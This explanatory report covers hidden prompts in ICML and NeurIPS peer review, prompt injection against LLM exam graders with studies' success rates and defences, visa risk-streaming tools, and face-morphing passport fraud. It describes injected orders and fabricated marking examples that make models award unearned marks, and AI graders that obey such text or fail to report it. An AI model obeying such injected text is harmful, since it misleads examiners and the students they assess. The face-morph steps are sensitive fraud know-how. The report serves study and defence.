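ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers, although some already had a full set of reviews. The conference accepted 26.6% of submissions that year. If these papers were typical, about 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted.

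### Adding a phrase and changing a verdict

Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers tested the hidden instruction on frontier models, and most followed it more than 80% of the time. It also worked in real reviews. The organisers' check flagged 795 reviews under Policy A and nearly 1,000 under Policy B, about 2.9% of some 34,000. They took no action on the Policy B reviews. In about 1,800 cases, then, a reviewer's chatbot followed text hidden in a paper, and the reviewer submitted the result without noticing or caring.

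An author who wants a better score needs those same steps to work, but also needs the LLM to obey an order to give a high score, which contradicts the reviewer's request to assess the paper. Including an odd phrase is easier because the LLM can do it and still write an honest review.

Rao and colleagues tried both kinds of instruction on models that are now old. An instruction in white text to include a made-up citation worked in 95% to 100% of reviews, depending on the model. When they instead hid a request for a rating of 9 or 10 in 50 papers, the average rating rose from 7.0 to 8.2. That is a large effect, but an average below 9 means that some reviews didn't comply. The gap between the two kinds of instruction may be wider on newer models, since Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 almost never raised a low score when a paper contained an instruction to do so. ICML's 80% therefore can't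 be used to estimate how often an author could get a favourable verdict with a hidden instruction.

Hidden instructions may not be the best way to get a better AI review. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, used software to reword only the abstract, without changing the science. The strongest version improved the AI's review about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original review recommended rejection. It raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 on Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 on GPT 5.4 Mini, and cost about a dollar per paper. A search for hidden text would not detect this method because it uses none.

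### The reviewers who escaped

The organisers admit that the method was easy to avoid and that people knew about it for almost the whole review period. A reviewer who knew about the instruction could delete it, or remove the two phrases from the LLM's answer. In tests by Rao and colleagues, having a second LLM reword the review did little to help reviewers avoid detection, because at least 94% of the made-up citations survived.

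The hidden text caught a small minority of the reviewers who broke the ban. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of respondents under Policy A told Kim and colleagues they had used an LLM. The survey excluded the 506 reviewers ICML had caught, who were less than 5% of those under the policy. Only 1,486 of the nearly 20,000 programme committee members answered, so the true share could be quite different. But Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, also classified only about half of a sample of Policy A reviews as written entirely by a person. Such detectors make mistakes, particularly with polished text.

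Models that ignored the instruction can't explain most of this gap. If they followed it 80% of the time, 795 matches would imply only about 1,000 reviews pasted from a chatbot that had received the paper. Most of the other reviewers who used LLMs probably did so in ways that wouldn't carry the phrases into the review. Across both policies, reviewers most often reported using LLMs to polish their own writing and to understand the paper. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes the review alone has broken Policy A, but the review won't contain the phrases.

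The test works even less well for enforcing Policy B. Reviewers under that policy were allowed to give an LLM the paper and have it polish their text, so the phrases might appear in a review that followed the rules. Yet 36.5% of them admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as having the LLM identify strengths and weaknesses.

### Rejecting a paper for its reviewer's conduct

The strongest case for the penalty is that the reviewers had promised other authors not to use LLMs, and some of those authors had specifically asked that no LLM be used on their work. ICML also announced the possible penalty in advance, and an author who takes part in reciprocal reviewing owes the conference a review.

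The case for the rejections is weaker when it comes to the co-authors. ICML had about three authors for every submission, so around a thousand other people probably lost a chance of publication. They may have agreed to the choice of reciprocal reviewer, but they could not supervise that person's reviews. ICML could have barred the reviewers from future conferences instead, although that would have done less to deter people with a paper currently under review.

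It is also unclear how much harm the ban prevented. Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 papers from Policy B to Policy A and compared them with 15,191 that stayed. The average score, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 3.31 under Policy A and 3.32 under Policy B, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. This suggests that a limited permission to use LLMs did little damage to the decisions. It doesn't show that chatbot reviews are harmless, since many people broke the rules under both policies and papers under Policy B could still have reviewers under Policy A. Authors may still reasonably object to a chatbot's review even if the score is the same.

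### A false alarm at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS adopted a similar method later that year. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential, and its organisers hid instructions in them to enforce the ban. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which can make hidden text visible. He told The Transmitter that he flagged and rejected the first of the eight papers he was reviewing because he thought its authors had tried to cheat. He withdrew the flag when he found hidden instructions in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them online.

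The organisers' own text had briefly turned a reviewer against a paper whose authors had done nothing wrong. Auer thinks other papers may have been treated the same way without anyone correcting the mistake. Nobody has published a count. The NeurIPS committee says it tells any reviewer who reports the text not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't help when a reviewer marks the paper down without reporting it.

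The committee had some warning that reviewers could mistake its hidden text for an author's. Early in ICML's review period, a reviewer wrote on Reddit that they had nearly reported the first paper in their batch for prompt injection before finding similar text in all the others. ICML's instructions told reviewers to report suspected injections and review the rest of the paper as normal. Two days into the review period, ICML added that it wouldn't penalise authors for hidden text that only tries to detect LLM use. A hidden instruction may therefore be an author's attempt to cheat, an author's permitted attempt to detect LLM use or the conference's own test. Reviewers who get used to finding official hidden text may also stop reporting attempts to cheat.

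NeurIPS may have given honest reviewers less protection from false matches than ICML did. The Transmitter's examples of the telltale phrases NeurIPS used include "The claims of the paper", which many people would write unprompted. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. If the phrases were also the same everywhere, ICML's error calculation wouldn't apply, because it depends on a separate random draw for each paper. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

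Auer objects mainly on principle, arguing that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He would rather discuss how reviewers should use AI than prohibit it. Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

Shah replies that the method is feasible and caught hundreds of people at ICML. He says researchers expressed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without effort. Shah helped to invent the method and shared it with NeurIPS, so he isn't a neutral judge of its reception. Several respondents to the ICML survey praised it but also called it "already obsolete", since both reviewers and newer models could get around it.

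They are probably right about its future, because the method depends on the same weakness that lets an author inject a request for praise. Any model that learns to ignore instructions inside a paper will also ignore the organisers' instructions. Many respondents wanted conferences to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of the reviews they submit, whatever tools they used. Others proposed that conferences provide their own LLM and log how reviewers use it.

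## Exam answers that tell the grading model what mark to give

A student can try the same kind of injection in an exam answer as a job applicant can in a résumé, because the grading model also receives the answer and the examiner's instructions in one prompt.

Estonia plans to hold its school-leaving exams on computers, beginning in 2027 with the exam at the end of basic school. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could mark the exam essays. It used 781 essays by year 9 students and 764 by year 12 students, from a national trial exam in 2024. Two human assessors had marked each essay on nine criteria, including argumentation, vocabulary and punctuation. Each criterion carries 0 to 3 points, so the maximum is 27. Each LLM marked one criterion at a time, and the researchers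 added up the nine marks.

In the table, bias is the average LLM mark minus the average human mark. Error is the average distance, above or below, between the LLM mark and the mean of the two human marks.

| Essays and model | Bias | Average error | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| Year 9, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| Year 9, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
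| Year 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| Year 9, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Year 12, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| Year 12, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

Karjus and colleagues' own figures contradict their conclusion that the LLM marks always stayed within the human range. That range is also generous, because it runs from the sum of the lower human marks on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones, and so can be much wider than the gap between the two assessors' totals. The year 12 results are more worrying. GPT-4.1 gave those essays almost five points more than people did, and a stricter prompt only reduced the excess to 4.27 points. Even without manipulation, leniency on that scale could pass a student whom both human assessors would fail.

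Human marking isn't consistent either. Two experts mark each essay in the real year 12 exam, and a third steps in if their marks differ by more than 30%. That happened with 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024.

### One sentence at the end of an essay

The researchers added a sentence to the end of 100 random year 9 essays, telling the model to give the maximum score, and had GPT-4.1 mark them again using a prompt with no protection against injected text. Marks rose by 6.43 points on average, with increases ranging from 2 to 16. GPT-4.1 had given year 9 essays an average of about 17.8 points, 9.2 below the maximum, so the average increase was roughly 70% of the points available.

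The study had no pass mark, but suppose it were 14 and GPT-4.1 would give a student's honest essay 10. The average gain would raise the essay's mark to 16.43, from a fail to a pass. With that gain, every essay with an honest mark from 8 to 13 would pass, but with the smallest gain, only those with an honest mark of 12 or 13 would.

Now suppose that people re-mark every essay within 1.5 points of the pass mark, from 12.5 to 15.5. Manipulated essays with honest marks of 8 or 9 receive 14.43 and 15.43, so a person reads them. Those with honest marks of 10 to 13 receive between 16.43 and 19.43 and pass without being re-marked. Without the injection, an essay with a mark of 13 would have gone to a human marker. Re-marking near the pass mark therefore works against small manipulations but can miss large ones.

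Karjus and colleagues suggest replacing one of the two human markers with a machine, partly because EU law treats exam marking as high-risk and requires human oversight. Averaging the two marks would only halve the effect of an injection. If both markers would give an essay 11 without an injection, the injection raises the machine's mark to 17.43 and the average to 14.2, which is still a pass. The gap between the two marks is 24% of the scale, so a rule that brings in a third marker when the gap exceeds 30% of the maximum mark wouldn't apply.

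A human marker would probably notice an instruction to award full marks. Many exams take answers as plain typed text, so students can't hide the instruction in white lettering, and it would look very odd at the end of an essay about healthy eating. But this protection depends on a person reading the answer.

### Three attacks on five models

A test of one sentence on one model can't show how common the weakness is. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) at Michigan State University tried three attacks on five models. (They are not the Li and colleagues who tested AI reviewers.) They collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science.

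They assumed a student who knows neither the question in advance, nor the marking scheme, nor the model. Each attack therefore had to use the same text for every question:

- Hand-written orders, in five versions, such as a claim that the marking scheme had changed.
- Orders that another LLM wrote and then improved over several rounds, using only the marks as feedback.
- A list of 32 fabricated marking examples, in which answers receive full marks whatever their quality.

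The study defines its success rate as

(answers whose mark rose) / (answers attacked).

Any rise in the mark counts, and a rise of one whole mark is substantial because the questions in the study carry 3 or 4 marks. The study had no pass mark, so it can't show how many results would change from fail to pass.

The average success rate was 56.9% across all models, attacks and subjects, but the models differed enormously. These are the results for the hand-written orders, averaged over the four subjects:

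| Model | Answers whose mark rose | Average change, as a share of the available marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | +61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | +43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | +23% |
| Qwen3 4B | 60% | +21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | −1.5% |

An answer with full marks can't gain any, so Llama's 100% implies that it hadn't consistently given full marks to any answer, which left the attacks a lot of room to raise marks. Claude was the only commercial model that resisted this attack better than the open models, although the study says that commercial models generally resisted better. Qwen3 4B, a very small open model, followed hand-written orders less often than Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 mini did.

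Claude often gave answers a lower mark when they contained an order. With the hand-written and the LLM-written orders, its average mark fell in six of the eight combinations of attack and subject, by up to 7.5% of the available marks. A student who tried a crude injection on a grader like this could therefore lose marks. The LLM-written orders were generally weaker than the hand-written ones, probably because the LLM that wrote them couldn't tell from a mark alone why an attempt had failed.

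The fabricated examples did work on Claude, raising between 20% and 72% of marks, depending on the subject. They contain no instructions, so they resemble data injection. Many real grading prompts include a few marked answers to show the model what each score looks like, and the attack imitates them. In one fabricated example, a blank answer gets full marks, and a detailed explanation praises things the student never wrote.

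This attack would be hard to carry out in an exam hall. A student would have to type out 32 marked answers from memory, and a word limit would cut most of them off. It's a more realistic threat to homework and online tests, where students can paste text.

### Larger models and a smaller effect

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, reached a more reassuring result with larger models. Over roughly 40,000 trials, they had models mark 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers out of 10, after inserting either one sentence or a long paragraph demanding full marks. The insertions raised marks by an average of about 2.6 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, or 0.7 points on the Estonian scale. On the older GPT-4o mini, they raised marks by nearly 20 percentage points, close to the 24 in the Estonian test.

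Unlike the other larger models, Gemini 3 Pro gave marks more than 10 percentage points higher when the long paragraph came at the start or in the middle of the longer papers. Its marks hardly rose when the paragraph came at the end.

Cheaper models in a family may be easier to manipulate, which would explain why the two studies got different results. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which did badly in the Michigan State study, are cheaper relatives of models that mostly resisted manipulation here. This matters because an exam board with tens of thousands of scripts to mark has an obvious reason to choose the cheaper model. But the studies used different attacks and papers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

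Even models that ignored an injection almost never reported it. The three larger models mentioned an injection in only 1.4% of trials, so an examiner who reads the model's comments would rarely learn that a student had tried to cheat.

### Warnings and guard models

The Michigan State team tested two kinds of defence, warning instructions and guard models. Warning instructions are sentences the examiner adds to the grading prompt, for example to mark where the student's answer begins and ends and to say that nothing inside it is an instruction. A guard model is a second model that checks inputs or outputs for signs of manipulation. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still raised the mark under each defence. The guard model in the table is PIGuard, the better of the two that the team examined most closely.

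| Model | Orders, with warning | Orders, with guard | Examples, with warning | Examples, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |

Warnings made some models much less likely to follow orders, but Llama still followed almost all of them. Warnings did little against the fabricated examples, which succeeded on Qwen about 85% of the time without a warning and 84% with one.

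A warning may work better if it comes before the student's answer. When the team measured how much weight Qwen gave to each sentence, a warning placed there reduced the weight on the injected instruction by about 55%. Two warnings later in the prompt reduced it by 28% and 32%. A model that has already read the instruction may be harder to steer away from it. But the three warnings also differed in wording, and less weight doesn't guarantee a correct mark.

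PIGuard detected 94% of answers with hand-written orders, 88% of those with LLM-written orders and 78% of those with fabricated examples. The other guard, OSS-Guard, detected 96% of the hand-written orders but only 7% of the LLM-written ones and 3% of the fabricated examples. An exam board that tested both guards only on the more familiar hand-written orders would have mistakenly thought OSS-Guard was better.

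The guard figures in the table also depend on a favourable assumption. Whenever the guard flagged a manipulated answer, Li and colleagues gave it the mark it would have received without the injection. A real exam board would have to remove the injected text or have a person mark the answer.

Both defences did little harm to honest answers. Warnings changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1% of the scale on average. The warnings did much less harm than the anti-cheating rule for résumés, perhaps because most of them told the model to ignore suspicious text, not to punish the writer. The published detection figures imply that PIGuard flagged about 0.4% of honest answers, or about 200 in an exam with 55,000 scripts. Having human markers check these scripts would take a few days' work, but giving the scripts zero would fail 200 honest students.

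### A strict examiner can do the same damage

An examiner can accidentally disrupt a model's grading. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) studied two computer science exams at a university in Saudi Arabia. Two people had marked every script. The computer vision exam was taken by 570 students and marked out of 35, and the two human markers differed by 2.61 points on average. With a neutral prompt, the best LLM was 1.64 points away from the average of the two human marks.

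The researchers then added a short preamble, of the kind a strict teacher might write, telling the model to be harsh, to award the lowest mark it could defend, and to "never give partial credit" if the code didn't run. Of 17 open models, 14 differed from the human marks by at least 8 points on average, about three times the gap between the two human markers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B averaged 0.00 out of 35, and GLM-4 9B averaged 0.56.

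Human graders had given these students about 26 points on average. With a pass mark of half the points, three sentences that nobody intended as an attack would take a typical student from a comfortable pass to zero. Channel separation can't prevent this, because the harmful words are in the part of the prompt that the model is supposed to follow.

The ban on partial credit was enough on its own to make two of three models stop marking, perhaps because it contradicted the marking scheme, which awarded points for each part of a task. The harsh tone wasn't the cause, since Mistral still didn't mark properly when "fair" replaced "harsh" and the other two sentences stayed the same. In two of the runs, between a fifth and two fifths of the scripts that got zero came with a written explanation that listed the points the student had earned.

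An exam board would quickly notice if every student got zero. It would have more trouble noticing the models that gave zero for one question and marked the rest normally, because the totals would look low but plausible.

The leading commercial models were much less affected. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75. These models still marked the answers, but a two-point shift can change the result in a borderline case.

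On the other exam, in machine learning with 1,038 students, the same preamble made ten of the open models worse and seven better. Most of those seven had been too generous with a neutral prompt, and the harsh wording happened to cancel this. A teacher who tested the preamble only on that exam, with one of the seven, might think it helps and use it on an exam where it makes the model fail most of the class.

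Extra training fixed the problem in five small open models. Habibullah and colleagues trained them on about 3,900 answers that people had marked. All five then agreed with the human markers at least as well as another human would, and the harsh preambles changed their average error by no more than 0.32 points. The study didn't test injections by students, so it doesn't show whether this training would make a model ignore those too.

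### New Zealand's writing test

New Zealand uses software to mark a national writing test, which students usually take in Year 10, and has published an unusual amount about how the marking works. The country's qualifications authority, NZQA, has used the software since 2025, according to its *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. Students need to meet literacy and numeracy requirements to receive NCEA, the main school qualification. RNZ's *NCEA hurdle trips up 15,000 students* (2026) reports that about 15,000 students in the last two years of school hadn't met them by the end of 2025, although that includes students who had trouble with reading or mathematics, not writing.

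NZQA reports that the software marked more than 55,000 scripts in May 2025 and that people checked over a third of them. An outside company supplied the software that year. NZQA first used an in-house version in May 2026.

Neither version uses a ChatGPT-style LLM to set the mark. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), a technical review that NZQA commissioned, describes the in-house version as built around DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that NZQA trained on scripts with human marks. The model scores each script for accuracy, content, language and structure.

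When a member of the public asked about prompt injection, NZQA replied in *Official Information Act Request* (2025) that it doesn't affect the marking model, because the model learned from human scores. The conclusion is probably right, but the reason is incomplete. The main protection is that a model of this kind only produces scores and isn't trained to follow instructions, so it would score an order to award full marks as part of the answer. Students could still try to game it in other ways. Karjus and colleagues point out that adding needless synonyms and technical terms can inflate a measure of vocabulary.

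NZQA's system does use an LLM in another role, to find scripts that are off topic or raise concerns about a student's safety and send them to human markers. In their independent *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) warn that students might use prompt injection to manipulate this check, though they think students are unlikely to know how it works. Manipulating the check wouldn't add marks directly, but it might stop an off-topic script from reaching a human marker.

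ClearPoint reports that in a test with 1,000 samples, every script the LLM flagged as off-topic was in fact off-topic (100% precision), but the LLM may have missed others. ClearPoint's review didn't include a full security assessment.

Dong and Darr describe how NZQA chose about 16,500 scripts, or 30% of the total, for human marking:

| Reason for human marking | Scripts |
|---|---|
| The system flagged low confidence or a safety concern | about 5,500 |
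| The machine gave very low or very high scores (a sample) | up to 1,000 |
| The total was near the pass mark | about 10,000 |

The markers don't see the machine's scores, so the scores can't influence them. NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, told 1News that the human mark prevails if the two differ (*AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests*, 2025). If a large manipulation lifts a script past the boundary check, the sample of very high scores may still include it, but a manipulated script with an ordinary passing score would probably escape both checks.

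Human re-marking matters even if nobody cheats. In a pilot with about 35,000 scripts, the software and the regular markers agreed about 80% of the time on whether a student had passed, so around one student in five would have had a different result. NZQA compares this with 87% agreement between people in one kind of check and 75% in another. The in-house model seems to score well. In May 2026, 84.5% of its totals for a single question were within one point of the human total, on a scale from 0 to 16, in a sample that deliberately included difficult cases. Because agreement near the pass mark was high, Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could consider re-marking fewer of those scripts. That would save money, but fewer people would be checking the scripts where a small manipulation is most likely to change the result.

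New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, plans to pilot machine marking in some end-of-year NCEA exams. In *Embracing AI in student assessments* (2025), it calls its approach "a bold step" compared with most other countries. Estonia's exam system already marks some reading and listening tasks automatically, but people still mark the essays. Some commercial tests have gone further, and Karjus and colleagues describe the scoring of PTE Academic, an English test, as fully automated.

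### The course where 47% tried it

No student is known to have passed a public exam because of injected text. In a well-documented case from university coursework, however, students manipulated an LLM and kept the marks.

In spring 2024, 1,028 students took an introduction to generative AI at National Taiwan University, where GPT-4 marked six of the assignments. In *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator*, Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who include the course's professor, report that 47% of the students they surveyed had tried to manipulate GPT-4's marking. Among engineering and computer science students it was 51%, and among liberal arts students 27%. The teachers hadn't forbidden this, because they thought the weakness of LLM graders was worth learning about, so the survey is weak evidence of how many students would cheat in an exam.

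The students also had a great advantage over exam candidates because they ran the grader themselves, up to about 80 times per assignment, and handed in whichever result they liked best. One student's submission was a single foreign word and an extra marking rule. When the teachers ran it through the grader 20 times, it averaged 3.6 out of 10 and mostly seems to have scored either 0 or 10. An attack that works 36% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in five attempts. Another submission told the model to use a different maximum and scored 94 out of 10 every time.

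Honest students could also get a better mark by resubmitting unchanged work. About 150 students complained that the same work got different marks on different runs, and one compared it to playing a slot machine.

The grading prompt for the essay already ended with a warning to ignore any changes to the marking rules. The teachers strengthened their prompts for later assignments, but students reported that the grader was still "ridiculously vulnerable".

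Finding the attempts afterwards was easier. The teachers gave GPT-4 the submissions and marks and asked it to look for manipulation. It flagged about 44% of students on the essay assignment, the same share that admitted to trying. The matching percentages are encouraging but don't prove that GPT-4 flagged the right students.

Chiang and colleagues let the manipulated marks stand. They hadn't told students about the check in advance, and they worried that publishing its prompt would help students learn to manipulate the check too. They don't report whether the extra marks changed anyone's final grade or turned a fail into a pass.

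## Visa applications sorted by risk and checked by face matching

Visa software usually works from facts on a form, such as nationality, income and past travel. Often it determines only how closely an official looks at the file, and the official decides whether to grant the visa. That can still change a person's chances even when nobody has cheated, as critics argued about the streaming tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020.

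### Green, amber and red

The Home Office processed about 2.9 million applications to enter the UK in 2015/16, most of them for visits. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes how it used the tool. Applicants filled in an online form, then went to a visa application centre to give their fingerprints, a photograph and supporting documents. Staff entered the details, and the tool ran the application through a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions. The Home Office supplied the tool with data on known abuses, such as visitors who had broken the conditions of their visas. The tool rated each application green (low risk), amber (medium risk) or red (high risk), and an officer then made the decision.

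The colour affected how much time the officer had for each application. At the Croydon office in south London, the daily target was 75 green visit applications, 35 amber or 25 red. In a working day of seven and a half hours, that is 6 minutes for a green case and 18 for a red one. Amber and red cases also got extra checks, such as a phone call to the applicant's employer.

The colour also affected whether a manager had to review the decision. Managers had to review refusals of green applications and approvals of red ones, but not decisions that matched the rating. An officer who wrongly agreed with the tool was therefore less likely to be corrected than one who wrongly disagreed with it.

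Croydon's officers made these decisions on visit visas in January and February 2017:

| Rating | Share refused | Share granted | Number of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 51.4% | 48.6% | 6,421 |
| Amber | 18.9% | 81.1% | 3,662 |
| Green | 3.6% | 96.4% | 13,560 |

Officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. This doesn't prove that the colour caused the refusals, because the tool was supposed to pick out weaker applications. To measure the colour's effect, the Home Office would have had to give similar applications different colours and compare the refusal rates.

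Officers granted nearly half of the red visit applications, and 72% of red applications to settle in the UK, compared with 62.5% of amber ones, so they clearly didn't just follow the colours. But when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to defend them. Bolt warned that confirmation bias could lead officers to look for evidence that fits the rating and give too little weight to the rest, and that the tool could become a "de facto decision-making tool".

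The ratings could also change even if the applicants' details stayed the same. Croydon staff recalled that temporarily removing a single question had turned some green cases amber.

### How past refusals fed the list

UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that the Home Office kept a list of nationalities whose applicants the tool automatically rated red, based on nationality alone. A nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events", which included overstaying and unauthorised work as well as visa refusals.

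An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a nationality joins the list when officers refuse more than 20% of its applicants. Officers refuse 15% of applicants after ordinary scrutiny and 30% of equally strong applicants after a red rating. Nationalities A and B both start at 15%. In one bad year A's refusal rate reaches 21%, and A joins the list. The next year all of A's applicants get a red rating and officers refuse 30% of them, which keeps A on the list, while B's refusal rate stays at 15%.

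The loop can occur even if officers make no mistakes. Every extra refusal of an applicant from A could be correct, and the same scrutiny would still have found just as many problems among applicants from B. The Home Office didn't disclose the tool's real weights, so outsiders can't tell how strong the effect was.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. UK equality law generally forbids discrimination by nationality, but it lets a minister authorise a "more rigorous examination" of applications from particular nationalities. The Home Office relied on such an authorisation, so the case depended largely on whether the tool only directed scrutiny or also influenced decisions.

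Home Office managers had told Bolt that the rating was simply an indicator of risk. In a letter of 3 August 2020, government lawyers denied that the tool was discriminatory and promised to redesign how applications "are allocated for decision making". Foxglove argued that the ratings had contributed to the decisions themselves, not only to the allocation of applications. According to the blog, Foxglove cited Bolt as finding that the tool had become a de facto decision-making tool, but Bolt had only warned that it might become one.

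A tool that only allocates cases can still change outcomes, because officers who look more closely at an application find more reasons to refuse it. This can happen even if every officer ignores the risk colour on the file.

The Home Office suspended the tool on 7 August 2020, according to the BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions*. In Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"* (2020), Foxglove calls this the first successful judicial review of a UK government algorithm. The campaigners got what they wanted, but the Home Office withdrew the tool before the court could rule on whether it was lawful.

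### The UK's later tools

The first replacement left out nationality. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, reports that staff checked four facts by hand:

- whether the applicant had recently travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries
- whether the trip would cost no more than 10% of the applicant's stated annual income
- whether the applicant or a sponsor had been in work for two years
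- whether the stay would be shorter than a month

Applicants who met at least three of these were "non-complex" and went to a junior decision maker. The rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one.

The Home Office began using nationality to sort visa applications again in October 2021, under a new ministerial authorisation. A month later it partly automated the sorting with a database called the Complexity Application Routing Solution, which inspectors found in use in January 2023. A nationality could be added to the new list because of asylum claims or refusals, but the only refusals that counted were those under two rules on false information and deception, a narrower set than before.

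The database also contained 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to senior staff. Each profile combined nationality with other facts. The justification for one broad profile was that about 6% of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. A new applicant who matched it could expect a longer wait, even though most people who matched had not claimed asylum.

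Some profiles depended on place names, which the database found by searching for particular words. Neal points out that people spell the same place name differently when they convert it from another alphabet. Two applicants from the same town could therefore get different treatment because of an honest difference in spelling.

Neal found the sorting broadly accurate and most decisions sound. Devine (2025), in *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system*, also finds little public sign that the Home Office uses AI to decide visa applications. Automation goes further in the UK's electronic travel authorisation, a short online application for visitors who don't need a visa. Software does most of the first checks on identity, criminal record and basic eligibility, and a caseworker reviews refused applications. Devine says errors in the Home Office's own records can cause wrong refusals.

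### Canada automates approvals but not refusals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada lets software approve parts of an application. According to the department's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), none of its tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal.

Applicants for a Canadian visitor visa must meet its conditions, such as having enough money for the trip (eligibility), and must not be barred from Canada for another reason, such as a criminal record (admissibility). The software can approve eligibility in routine cases. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain people whom Canada had approved to visit in the previous ten years. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. If the software doesn't approve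 eligibility, the officer assesses that too.

Canada also has an electronic travel authorisation, for which software can give some applicants final approval without an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*.

Canadian officers don't see the equivalent of a red rating. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the department's assessment of its visitor visa tool and found that officers aren't told the tool's rules or given its analysis. The tool is a decision tree, like the UK's. Government scientists who reviewed it recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept it because a decision tree is easier to explain.

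Hiding the analysis removes the most obvious source of confirmation bias, but perhaps not all of it. An officer who knows that software approves the easy cases might suspect any file that arrives without an approval. The department says it trains officers not to draw that conclusion. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, argues that officers look for reasons to refuse once a file is flagged as high-risk, though she has seen risk language in officers' notes only a few times in thousands of cases. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted them. The department replies that its tools don't make or alter decisions.

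The EU has planned similar checks. In 2020 Statewatch reported that they would use "screening rules" and "risk indicators" to assess everyone who applies for a short-stay visa to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without internal border checks. Statewatch expected the checks to carry many of the same risks as the UK's tool.

The British and Canadian systems divide the work like this:

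| System | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| UK streaming tool, 2015–2020 | Rates risk by colour | Grants or refuses |
| UK visit visas, January 2023 | Sorts into complex and non-complex | Grants or refuses |
| UK travel authorisation, 2025 | Does most of the first checks | Reviews refused applications |
| Canadian visitor visas | Approves eligibility in routine cases and assigns the rest | Checks admissibility, makes all refusals and the final decision |
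| Canadian travel authorisation | Gives some final approvals | Decides the rest |

Canada's design protects honest applicants from automatic refusal. But a dishonest applicant gains most by looking routine, because an officer may then never examine eligibility closely. Officers can reconsider eligibility, but only if they come across something that makes them doubt the approval.

### Two people on one passport

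All these systems assume that the applicant is the person in the passport. Border gates check this by comparing the traveller's face with the passport photo, and face morphing can defeat the comparison. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide from NIST, explains the fraud. In a typical case it works like this:

1. Someone blends photos of two people into one face. One of them is entitled to the passport and the other isn't. The result is most convincing if they are of the same sex and of similar age and race.
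2. The person who is entitled to the passport applies for it with the blended photo.
3. The passport office accepts the photo and issues a genuine passport.
4. The other person travels on it. The photo resembles both of them, so a border guard or a face-matching gate may let either one through.

The security features of the passport don't help, because the passport is real. Only the photo is false.

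A gate computes a similarity score for the two faces and opens if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60, two photos of the same person usually score 80 to 95, and photos of strangers score below 30. A good morph might score 68 against each of the two people blended into it, so both would pass. The operator could raise the threshold to 75, but that would also reject an honest traveller whose photo is nine years old and scores 70.

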